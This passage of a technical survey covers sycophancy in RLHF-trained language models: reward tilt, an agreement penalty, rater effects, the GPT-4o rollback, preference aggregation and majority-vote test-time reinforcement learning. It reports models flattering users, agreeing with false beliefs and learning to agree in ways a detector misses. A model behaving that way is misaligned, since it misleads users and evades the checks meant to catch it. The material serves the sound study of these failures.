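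The same reward model both measured the tilt and selected the answers, which makes this second result less surprising. The result does show that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another model's answers. Shapira and colleagues also compared a policy before and after RLHF and found more sycophancy afterwards, but only in one pair of models.

The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain. Instructions to support the user probably make responses warmer and more confident, and the reward models may have scored that style instead of the agreement. The experiment did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts fit the definition of sycophancy poorly, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The experiment also started with reward models that were already trained, so it could not trace the tilt back to raters' choices.

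### A penalty on agreement

A developer who knows that agreement with a false claim earns too much can subtract the excess. In the first example, taking 0.5 points off every agreeing answer makes the two kinds of answer equal again, and the policy ends at 30%, where it began. The general formula for the penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{b}\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

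where $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average weight $e^{br}$ of the starting policy's agreeing answers and $m_{\text{correct}}$ is that of its correcting ones. In the example with the charming answers, the penalty at pressure 2 is 0.86 points, even though agreeing answers earn less on average.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among the policies that avoid an increase in sycophancy, their penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have reached. The penalty leaves the odds between any two correcting answers the same as under ordinary training, so the model keeps whatever else it learned about good corrections. Since a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, they also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement steady on average. Neither version reduces sycophancy below its starting level.

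Shapira and colleagues did not try the penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection by subtracting a similar signal from the reward. It remains unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one does.

The formula also assumes that the developer can recognize agreement and knows which users are wrong. A developer who didn't know which users are wrong would also penalize answers that agree with users who are right. Agreement is easy to recognize when an answer opens by telling the user he is right, but much harder when the answer only selects facts that support his view. To detect agreement, Shapira and colleagues suggest a language-model judge, a small trained classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activations, and they warn that training may exploit the errors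 of any of these.

Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in five. With the penalty at 0.5 and pressure at 2, agreement rises from 30% to 37%. At pressure 10 it reaches 93%, and training would have taught the model to agree almost entirely in ways the detector misses.

### Where the preference for agreement comes from

Early evidence on raters comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which labelled the features of responses in a public dataset of human comparisons and used a regression to estimate how much each feature helped a response win. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also helped. In a non-negligible share of cases, both people and reward models preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

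A response that matches the user's beliefs isn't sycophantic if the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the same dataset and two others using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure toward agreement also varied with the subject, how open the user was, and how the raters' task was set up. This unevenness fits the finding that the reward tilt is positive on a minority of prompts.

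Shapira and colleagues describe two reasons why a rater might choose agreement over a correction. He may want the answer to be supportive and spare the user embarrassment, even if he knows the user is mistaken. Or he may share the user's mistaken belief, so that the agreeing answer looks correct to him. In the second case, like Prendergast's boss, he has only his own opinion to go by.

The second reason would make it matter who rates the answers. Suppose a quarter of people believe that muscle turns into fat. Believers choose the answer that agrees with this belief 90% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. The results then depend heavily on whether the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

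| Who rates the answers | Chance that agreement wins | Reward tilt | Agreement after training (start 30%, pressure 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people, picked at random | 37.5% | −0.51 | 13% |
| The user, who holds the belief | 90% | +2.20 | 97% |

The figures are invented, but Shapira and colleagues use the reasoning behind them to conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when raters write their own prompts. They did not test this. A test would require both the people who wrote the prompts and a group of strangers to judge the same answers. Even if the conjecture is right, using strangers helps only when the misconception is uncommon. If 70% of people believed that muscle turns into fat, random raters would choose the answer that agrees with that belief 69% of the time.

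### Whether comparison is at fault

A rater who likes agreement could show this in a comparison, a score out of five or a thumbs-up. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, nevertheless blames positive preferences themselves. When a rater picks the better of two answers, he compresses judgements about accuracy, tone, detail and much else into one choice. Cheng argues that agreement with the user is a simple feature that survives this compression, but that no amount of data can recover the difference between a better answer and a merely more agreeable one. Cheng claims that identifying what is wrong with an answer avoids this problem, because errors are distinct and a rater can check them one at a time.

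*Via Negativa* is a position paper without new experiments. Part of its evidence is a method that penalizes wrong reasoning without rewarding correct reasoning, and that does as well on mathematics as methods that do both. In mathematics, though, an answer key determines what is wrong, so the success may come from the key. The group-relative formula also produces the same advantages whether right and wrong answers receive 1 and 0 or 0 and −1. Cheng also cites lower sycophancy in Claude models, whose developer, Anthropic, relies partly on written principles. But models from different companies differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the cause.

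The prompts with a negative tilt are the clearest evidence against a structural fault. The three reward models in that experiment learned from human comparisons, yet they did not favour agreement on most prompts. Where they favoured correction, stronger selection made the answers more truthful. The positive tilt on a third of prompts is still a serious defect, as Cheng could argue, but the comparison format was the same throughout, so a defect that varies by prompt must depend on something else.

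Negative feedback can also reflect a wish to hear agreement. If a user believes that muscle turns into fat and is asked what is wrong with a response that corrects this, they may well say that the correction is false. Cheng's remedy works when someone can verify the error, but does little when the judgement is another opinion.

#### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

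OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

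A thumbs-up rates one response without comparing it to another. If OpenAI's account is right, such ratings helped cause the best-known case of sycophancy in a released model. The signal also included thumbs-down ratings, but they did not prevent the problem. The raters had written the prompts themselves, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most sycophancy. The case does not prove their conjecture, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

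The case also shows that even a small weight on a biased signal may be enough to change which behaviour is rewarded. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 0.5 points above agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 2 points above corrections. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two, the combined reward favours agreement when the thumbs signal has more than 20% of the weight.

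OpenAI's checks failed to catch the problem partly because they relied on similar judgements. Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, judging by measures such as their thumbs ratings and their choices between side-by-side answers. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' reactions. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process.

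#### Rating answers together or one at a time

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both scores and comparisons for the same prompts and responses, which can show whether raters judge answers differently when they compare them. Annotators first scored each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then said which of the two was better and by how much. The two kinds of judgement were very similar, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But comparisons picked up finer distinctions. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

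Reward models trained on the two formats did about equally well on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The best model trained on separate scores reached 93.0%, and the best trained only on comparisons reached 92.7%. A model trained on comparisons without the strength of the preferences reached 91.5%. These results make it unlikely that training on comparisons makes reward models worse in general, but RewardBench doesn't measure sycophancy, and a model could score well on it while favouring agreement on prompts where sycophancy is a concern.

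The format has a clearer effect when language models serve as evaluators. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate chief executives and job applications, one at a time or in groups of three or five. Its ratings were more spread out in groups. They were also more accurate for the applications, whose quality the researchers had set in advance. On an ordinary five-point scale, the average error fell from 0.75 points to about 0.51 when the model rated five applications together.

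Joint rating raised the executives' average rating and lowered the applications', so it did not shift the model's ratings in a consistent direction. The accuracy result also has a weakness, because GPT-5-mini both wrote and rated the applications, and "quality" meant the level at which it had been told to write.

In a third study, raters saw an objective but noisy measure of how well each worker had done a task. GPT-5-mini rated the workers one at a time, and its ratings were close to the statistically best estimate. Human raters with the same information gave about 10 points more out of 100 when they knew that the rating would determine the worker's bonus, while the model's ratings did not change. Good information made separate rating accurate, and the human raters' bias came from a wish to be kind rather than from rating workers separately.

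These studies bear on sycophancy only indirectly, because nobody in them expressed a false belief for the evaluator to endorse. Placing a correction beside an agreeing answer might alert a rater to the mistake, or it might make the correction seem rude by contrast. To find out, researchers could randomly assign raters either to compare agreeing and correcting answers in pairs or to score the same answers individually, then fit a reward model to each set of judgements and compare how strongly the models favour agreement.

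### When the evaluators disagree

So far the evaluator has mostly had a single set of preferences, but reward models usually learn from many people. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. If the starting policy gives each answer half the time, the odds of A after training are 1.5 raised to the power of the pressure.

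Many developers also combine the raters' judgements before fitting the reward model. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes taking a majority vote among each comparison's annotators as standard practice. If five randomly chosen raters judge each comparison, A wins the vote 68% of the time, and the reward gap grows to 0.77.

| Pressure | Share of A if every rater's choice counts | Share of A after votes of five |
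|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 68% |
| 2 | 69% | 82% |
| 10 | 98% | over 99.9% |

At pressure 1, with every choice counted, the policy reproduces the raters' split exactly, but at pressure 10, the answer that 40% of people prefer has almost disappeared. Researchers call this preference collapse. The policy conforms to the majority of its evaluators, even though no rater needs to have seen another's choice and no sample copies another.

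Concentrating on the majority's answer can help or harm, depending on the question. If raters judge a matter of fact independently and are usually right, it makes the policy more accurate than a typical rater. If A and B are two styles of joke, it reduces diversity. If the 40% are specialists and the rest share a misconception, training discards the specialists' evidence and teaches the policy the misconception. The policy then makes that mistake even with users who express no view, so this would be an error acquired from its raters rather than sycophancy.

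Developers sometimes discard tasks on which annotators disagree before training begins. To keep unreliable labels out of the data, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most and the 22% on which their preferences averaged out to roughly zero. But *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that annotators may disagree because a request is ambiguous or because they have different values, and that earlier research found majority votes under-represent some social groups.

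The comparisons may not show which kind of disagreement is present. A 60/40 split in favor of response A could come from two groups with firm, opposite tastes or from a population in which everyone leans slightly toward A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs cannot identify the underlying groups, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

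#### A majority favourite that loses

With three or more answers, the majority's favourite does not always win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) draws on a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices from people with different preferences ranks answers by Borda count. Under this voting rule, an answer gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another.

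In the paper's example, two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore comes first, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours.

Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these five people's rankings, with every pair compared equally often, puts red 0.31 points above blue. Training from an even start at pressure 10 then produces a policy that answers red about 95% of the time. If green, which nobody ranks first, is removed, blue beats red in 60% of comparisons, and the same training produces a policy that answers blue 98% of the time.

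Green changes the outcome between red and blue because all five people rank red above green, but only three rank blue above green. The choice of answers in the comparison data can therefore determine which one the reward model scores highest, even if every rater's opinions are consistent and never change. If a developer draws that data from a model's own samples, the mix of samples influences the ranking before training begins.

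*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists further consequences of the Borda rule. Adding near-copies of an answer can change the winner, training may lose rare but important preferences, and raters who understand the rule can choose their labels to influence the result.

Rankings also omit how strongly people feel. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case with three strategies for answering queries, one of which does the most good overall but never ranks first on any query. The Borda rule, and therefore RLHF, selects a different one. This could happen if the selected strategy were slightly better on most queries and disastrous on the rest, because a ranking records a narrow loss and a disaster the same way.

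*Jackpot!* proposes a different voting rule, the maximal lottery, which always selects the answer that beats every other answer head to head, if one exists. In the example, it would choose blue whether or not green is an option. However, it doesn't protect minorities when only two answers are available. If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of A, it would give A every time.

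## Rewarding agreement with the majority of samples

A developer who has neither an answer key nor raters can use the majority answer among a model's own samples as the reference. Zuo and colleagues introduced this approach in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the simplest form of peer-agreement reward. TTRL trains a model on the questions it is about to answer, without their answers, and rewards each sample for agreeing with the majority.

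### From a vote to a reward

In this version of the 17 × 24 example, nobody has worked out the answer. The model samples a group of answers, and the developer treats the most frequent one as the label, even if it makes up less than half of the group. Each sample that matches the label earns 1, and every other sample earns 0. GRPO converts these rewards into group-relative advantages and updates the policy, which makes the most frequent answer more likely in the next group. The model then samples that group, and its most frequent answer becomes the new label.

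*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) follows the original recipe of 64 samples per vote, 32 of which go into the update.

The method can help because a vote is often more accurate than a single sample. If a policy gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote of nine samples is right 73% of the time. With probability 0.7, the vote is right 90% of the time. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with far less than half the votes. On such questions the vote replaces an answer key, and training makes single answers about as reliable as the vote.

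### Large gains, partly from other sources

The original gains were large. Liao and colleagues, who reuse the original figures where they can, report that the accuracy of a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier ones. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train the same model on a separate set of problems with true answers. It reached 14.3% on AIME 2024 and 72.8% on MATH-500, so training with votes on the test questions worked about as well as training with true answers to other questions.

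However, most of the gain on MATH-500 may have little to do with votes on its questions. When Liao and colleagues applied TTRL only to the AIME problems, the same model scored 65.5% on MATH-500, achieving about four fifths of the full improvement. Perhaps the model mainly learned to finish its solutions and state its answers in the expected form, which it could learn from any group of mathematics problems. The experiment does not show whether this or better reasoning explains the gain.

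More recently, *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tested TTRL on a larger group of seven models, using six sets of questions, and found an average gain of 20.4 points. This figure is probably too high, because some of the untrained scores are inconsistent. The paper reports that an untrained Qwen3-8B scored 82% on MATH-500 but only 58% and 45% on its two hardest levels, which contain just over half the problems. Even with perfect scores on the other levels, the overall score would be only about 74%.

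*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared TTRL with training on the true answers to the same questions. On a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 12% to 49% with TTRL and to 88% with the true answers. The 88% may partly reflect memorization, since the model trained on the test answers. Even so, TTRL's majority vote was a poor substitute for the true answers here.

### When the majority is wrong

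Now suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.6. A majority vote of nine samples picks the right answer about 27% of the time. If the right answer's probability is 0.3, the vote picks it only about 10% of the time. The vote makes the more common answer look more certain than it is, whether that answer is right or wrong.

The group-relative formula then penalizes the minority. In a group of eight that splits six to two, each of the two dissenters gets an advantage of −1.73, whether or not they are right. If they were right, an answer key would give them +1.73, so replacing the key with a vote would reverse the direction of their update without changing its size.

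Mehrish and Vascon argue that even a wrong label can be useful if the model's errors are scattered, because most wrong answers then differ from the label and correctly receive no reward. This helps explain why the rewards can look accurate when the labels are not. Shen and colleagues found that about 94% of the rewards for one model on MATH-500 were correct.

But training can reinforce a mistake even when most rewards are correct. Suppose three of 32 samples share a mistake, one is right, and the other 28 are each wrong in a different way. The vote picks the shared mistake, yet 28 of the 32 rewards are correct. Each copy of the shared mistake gets an advantage of +3.11, while the right answer and the scattered errors each get −0.32, so training reinforces only the shared mistake on this question. In the MATH-500 check, rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of the remaining reward errors by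 the end of training.

### How chance decides between two close answers

If two answers start close together, chance can determine which one the policy ends up giving. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derived the probability of each outcome. They first consider a policy with a separate adjustable score for each answer. When the updates are small, the answer that starts in second place wins with probability

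$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the initial gap, the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's probability to the runner-up's. The step size $\eta$ sets how far each update moves the scores, and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The runner-up wins if a normally distributed random disturbance exceeds the initial gap.

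For groups of nine with only two possible answers, and advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation, $\sigma$ is about 0.46. The table applies the law to cases where the right answer starts in second place. At a step size of 0.1, a five-to-four vote moves the log odds by about 0.05.

| Starting probability of the right answer | It wins the first vote | Training ends on it, step size 0.1 | Training ends on it, step size 0.02 |
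|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 45% | 29% | 11% |
| 0.45 | 38% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.40 | 27% | 0.3% | practically 0% |

If the right answer starts out less likely than a wrong one, it has a much better chance of winning the first vote than of winning in the end. A single vote changes the policy only slightly, and the answer that was most likely at the start wins most of the later votes. Smaller steps spread the outcome over more votes, which reduces the role of chance. A lower learning rate therefore makes the model more likely to settle on the answer it initially preferred, whether or not that answer is correct.

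Early votes matter most because an answer that takes the lead becomes more likely to win the next vote. At a step size of 0.1, half of the noise that affects the outcome occurs in the first seven updates or so. Later votes still vary, but by then the leading answer is usually too far ahead for another to catch up.

#### When answers share parameters

In a real network, updating one answer also changes the scores of others because they share parameters. For example, option A might narrowly lead option D on a question, with option C far behind. Training on the majority vote will lower C's score. If the network's parameters link A closely to C, A's score will fall too, and D may overtake A without winning more votes.

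Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover. It moves the boundary between the starting points from which A wins and those from which D wins, so that the boundary no longer lies at an exact tie. The formula gains a shift $s$, and the noise constant now depends on the network too:

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{g + s}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Developers can calculate $s$ before training by measuring how strongly an update to each answer would change the others. With a gap of 0.2, a step size of 0.1 and the earlier value of $\sigma$, the runner-up wins about 8% of the time without spillover. A shift of −0.3 raises that to about 76%, even though the leader still starts with more votes.

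#### Predictions on MMLU-Pro

Hwang and colleagues tested their theory on three models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, using 500 ten-option questions for each model from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. The models answered with a single letter. In the main experiments, each run trained a model on one question until a letter reached a probability of 95%. For the smallest Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so accuracy often depended on which answer training favored.

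Before training, the researchers simulated each race from the measured links between answers and recorded the predicted winner's chances. They later compared these forecasts with a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. They scored both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened. Lower is better, and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. Among the Qwen-7B runs with uncertain outcomes, the forecasts scored 0.117 and the fitted model about 0.183. The forecasts also scored better than the fitted model for the two smaller language models.

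The formula with the shift did almost as well as the simulation wherever the two leading answers were expected to stay ahead of the rest. Without the shift, the formula matched the outcomes only if the researchers used steps 12 to 40 times larger than the actual ones. The forecasts ranked the outcomes well, but the probabilities were too extreme for the two smaller models and not extreme enough for the largest.

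The team also trained sets of up to 64 questions together, some of them for 300 steps. In these longer runs, 1,792 questions reached the 95% threshold, and no other answer later overtook the leading one on any of them. This is strong evidence of lock-in, but the runs used only single-letter answers and had neither the KL penalty nor a bonus for exploring other answers.

Training questions together also made the initial leader less likely to win. It won on 68% of questions in sets of 64, compared with 83% when each question had a separate model. Questions that settled early kept shifting the others toward their winning letters, even though one question's answer is no evidence about another's.

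### Early votes and early diners

This resembles an information cascade because the votes of the first groups of samples change the policy that later samples come from.

The first diners each have a tip about the restaurants, but the first groups of samples add only random variation. Any evidence about the right answer is in the policy's starting probabilities, and luck in the early votes can only help the answer that those probabilities rank lower. This luck can make the right answer lose if it starts ahead, but it is the only way the right answer can win if it starts behind.

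Lock-in is also harder to undo. A small piece of news can reverse a cascade, whereas further training on majority votes makes lock-in firmer.

Whether this is herding depends on what counts as the samples' own information. The samples had no private signals to lose. But a policy split 55 to 45 between two answers represents real uncertainty, and lock-in removes that uncertainty without any new evidence about which answer is correct.

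### Right answers that disappear

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for lock-in in longer mathematical solutions. They tracked three models' results on individual problems during TTRL, not just the average score. In their main count, the models could reliably solve 44.5% of problems before training. The models learned to solve only 0.7% of problems during training, while their accuracy fell on 21.6%.

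The "extinction window" is the early period in which right answers still have enough votes to win. The researchers tracked it using the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, right answers made up 41.1% of samples on MATH-500 while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% after the flip rate collapsed. Among problems that ended with a wrong majority answer, the right answer had about 58% of votes at the start and almost none by the final third of training.

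That pattern fits a race that ends early, but the 58% is higher than one would expect from the law, because a right answer that wins most of the early votes should usually win in the end too. Shared parameters are a possible reason, since training on other problems can shift the boundary or make an answer less likely. Lin and colleagues suggest something similar, that pressure on hard problems erodes performance on easier ones, but they did not test it directly.

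The damage was greatest in the weakest model, the small Llama model, whose accuracy fell on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Yet the Llama model's overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If it had stopped producing any right answers on the problems where it got worse, its overall accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%. It must still have answered many of those problems correctly some of the time, so the 53.8% figure overstates how often right answers disappeared entirely.

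In separate experiments by Shen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one right answer in 32 samples on 67% of MATH-500 questions after ordinary TTRL, compared with 92% after training on true answers. On a set of 40 competition problems, the figures were 50% and 95%. After TTRL, even repeated sampling no longer found the answers to many questions.

#### Collapse as an end point

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general result as a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*: under a majority reward, the probability of the policy's most likely answer converges to 1 as training continues, even if that answer is wrong.

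The proposition needs two qualifications. Under Hwang and colleagues' law, the runner-up sometimes wins when groups are finite, so the final answer need not be the one that was most likely at the start. A KL penalty also keeps the policy from becoming certain, though a light penalty makes little difference. If the most likely answer starts at 60%, always wins the vote and earns a reward of 1, the best policy gives it 80% with a penalty weight of 1 and more than 99.9% with a weight of 0.1.

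Zhang and colleagues also point out that a model could earn full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Its samples would always agree, so the group-relative advantages would all be zero and further training would not push the model away from that answer. This is an extreme case, and their own comparison shows that ordinary runs can end long before anything like it happens. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.2% whether it was trained with majority votes or with GRPO using true answers.

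### Repairs that use the same samples

Several methods keep the basic training loop but change how it turns the samples' answers into rewards. Some only count the samples differently, without adding outside information. These can work if right answers differ from wrong ones in some way other than frequency.

Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, uses the history of the votes. It reduces rewards while the majority keeps changing, gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips many updates once a contested question has settled. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 2.1 to 5.1 points higher than with TTRL, depending on the model. The share of degraded problems for the small Llama model fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

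Du and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing vote with a reward based on the whole distribution of answers. Their method, DARE, gives an answer a higher reward if it is common and if the model was certain while writing it. It also adds a bonus for rare answers the model was certain of, and discards the rarest answers. Across five benchmarks, DARE raised accuracy over TTRL by an average of 2.6 points for one model and 2.0 for another. In its best-known result, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 19.8%, a relative improvement of 25.3%, or about one more problem out of 30.

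Rewarding minority answers may protect them less than it seems. In the group that splits six to two, if the model is equally certain of both answers and there is no bonus, the six earn 0.75 each and the two earn 0.25 each. The group-relative formula still gives each of the two −1.73. When a group contains only two answers, partial reward for the minority answer doesn't change its score unless it changes which answer earns more. DARE can do that when the model is much more certain of the minority answer.

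CoRE (Consensus Rewards via Equilibrium), the method of Mehrish and Vascon, searches for a group of samples that support one another. It links samples that give the same answer, and strengthens a link when the two solutions use similar wording and the model was confident in both. It then repeatedly shifts weight toward well-connected samples until the weights reach an equilibrium, which determines the group.

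The calculation starts with equal weight on every sample, so the larger group has an advantage. Ignoring confidence, a right minority of size $n$ prevails over a wrong majority of size $m$ only if

$$c_{\text{right}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\; c_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $c$ is the strength of the links within each group. Eight right samples against 24 wrong ones would need links about 3.3 times as strong. With the confidence gap that the researchers observed, the required ratio falls to slightly below 1. If the model is more confident in its mistakes, the ratio rises instead, and a right minority is even less likely to win.

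Over the 42 combinations of models and questions, CoRE gained 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for TTRL. It did better than TTRL in 27 combinations, did worse in 13 and tied in two. It beat TTRL with all seven models on the second-hardest level of MATH-500, but with only one on the full set.

### Repairs that add outside information

T³RL, a method from Liao and colleagues, adds evidence from outside the vote. A second language model turns each solution into a short program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that sample gets extra weight, for instance five votes instead of one. If eight samples split six to two and only the two dissenters are verified, the dissenters win by ten votes to six.

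T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. For the small mathematics model, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% with TTRL to 20.8% with T³RL. When a language model checked the samples without running code, accuracy reached 18.3%, so the program's output accounted for about half of the gain. Taking more votes did not make up for their lower quality, since T³RL reached 20.0% with 16 samples, well above TTRL with 64.

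For this model, the verifier judged only about 73% of solutions correctly, because it can misread a solution when it writes the program. This is a reason to give verified samples more votes rather than discard the rest, which worked less well.

TRUER, from Shen and colleagues, uses true answers to a different set of questions to train a second model, the rectifier, to judge whether a solution is correct. Training puts extra emphasis on majority answers that are wrong and minority answers that are right. The rectifier then stays fixed while it checks votes on the new questions. If it rejects the most common answer, it checks the second most common, and if it rejects both, no sample receives a reward.

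In one of the paper's examples, 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 are wrong in other ways. Under a majority vote, each right answer gets an advantage of −1.13. If the rectifier rejects the majority answer and accepts the runner-up, each right answer gets +1.48. If it rejects both, all the advantages are zero, so the samples neither improve nor harm the policy.

TRUER reduced the number of incorrect rewards from 5,100 to 3,365 on 92,160 samples from one training run. It rewarded far fewer wrong answers but withheld reward from more right ones. Training with TRUER gave higher accuracy than TTRL in all nine tested combinations. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 56.1% to 59.4%, which closed about 38% of the gap to training on the true answers.

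| Method | Basis for changing the vote | Adds outside information? | Result compared with majority-vote TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL-Guard | How often the majority changes, and how many votes other answers get | No, it reweighs the same samples | 2.1 to 5.1 points higher on average, by model |
| DARE | Frequency and certainty | No, it reweighs the same samples | 2.6 and 2.0 points higher on average for two models |
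| CoRE | Similarity of solutions, and confidence | No, it reweighs the same samples | 1.3 points higher on average |
| T³RL | Results of running code | Yes | 1.5 to 2.9 points higher on average, by model |
| TRUER | A judge trained on answers to other questions | Yes | Higher in all nine combinations |

The average gains do not show that either kind of repair is better. They are hard to compare because they come from different models and benchmarks, and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Outside information should matter most where a model makes the same mistake often and confidently, since reweighing its samples would then tend to confirm the mistake.

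One experiment by Liao and colleagues comes close to that situation. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. An untrained model solved 52.1% of them. Training on majority votes lowered this to 48.6%, while T³RL, which checked each solution with a logic solver, raised it to 78.5%. Liao and colleagues did not try any of the reweighing methods on the puzzles, and one of them might have prevented the decline.

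## Peer scores designed to reward information instead of agreement

A majority reward rewards a sampled answer for matching the others, even when they are all guesses. Peer prediction scores each person's report against other people's reports, without an answer key, but designs the rewards so that people benefit from reporting honestly. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) also calls it information elicitation without verification, because it is meant for questions whose answers may be impossible to check, such as how good an essay is.

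### Predicting a peer instead of matching one

Suppose a shop asks buyers whether a product works as advertised. Nine products in ten do, and each buyer's experience is accurate 80% of the time. A buyer whose copy seems faulty should still think there is a 69% chance that the product works, and a 62% chance that another buyer will say it does. If the shop pays buyers for agreeing with each other, she can expect to earn more by saying that the product works.

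In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a different payment, which rewards a report for how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026). The shop can turn each report into a forecast because it knows the 90% and 80% figures. If the buyer says the product works, the shop forecasts a 78% chance that her peer will also say it works. If she reports a fault, that chance falls to 62%. If the shop pays her one point minus the squared error of the forecast, a buyer with a faulty copy earns an average of 0.76 points for an honest report and 0.73 for a dishonest one.

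A score of this kind is highest on average when the forecast matches what the person really believes, so she should report honestly if her peers do. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) states the condition formally. For every signal $y_i$ and every false report $r_i$,

$$\operatorname{E}\big[S(y_i, y_j) \mid y_i\big] > \operatorname{E}\big[S(r_i, y_j) \mid y_i\big]$$

where $S$ is the payment and $y_j$ is the peer's honest report. Economists call this a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium: anyone who lies while the others are honest loses by it.

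The method requires all buyers to start with the same expectations and the shop to know what they are. Each buyer's experience must also be evidence about what her peer will report. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that without this link, a buyer who always gives the same report earns at least as much as one who reports honestly. If a designer knows a policy's probabilities, one sample from that policy gives the designer no evidence about another sample on the same prompt.

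Honesty is only one of the equilibria. If every buyer says that every product works, each earns 0.95 points, compared with an average of 0.81 when all are honest, and anyone who reports a fault earns less. This equilibrium is uninformative because reports no longer depend on what people know. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that peer prediction always has such equilibria. Some later methods give higher scores for honesty than for the alternatives. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes one, but it still requires the designer to know the whole common prior.

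### Answers more common than predicted

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, frees the shop from having to know any probabilities. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer $k$ earns

$$\log \frac{\text{share of people who gave answer } k}{\text{average share that people predicted for } k}$$

where the average is geometric. People also earn points for accurate predictions. An answer therefore pays when it turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

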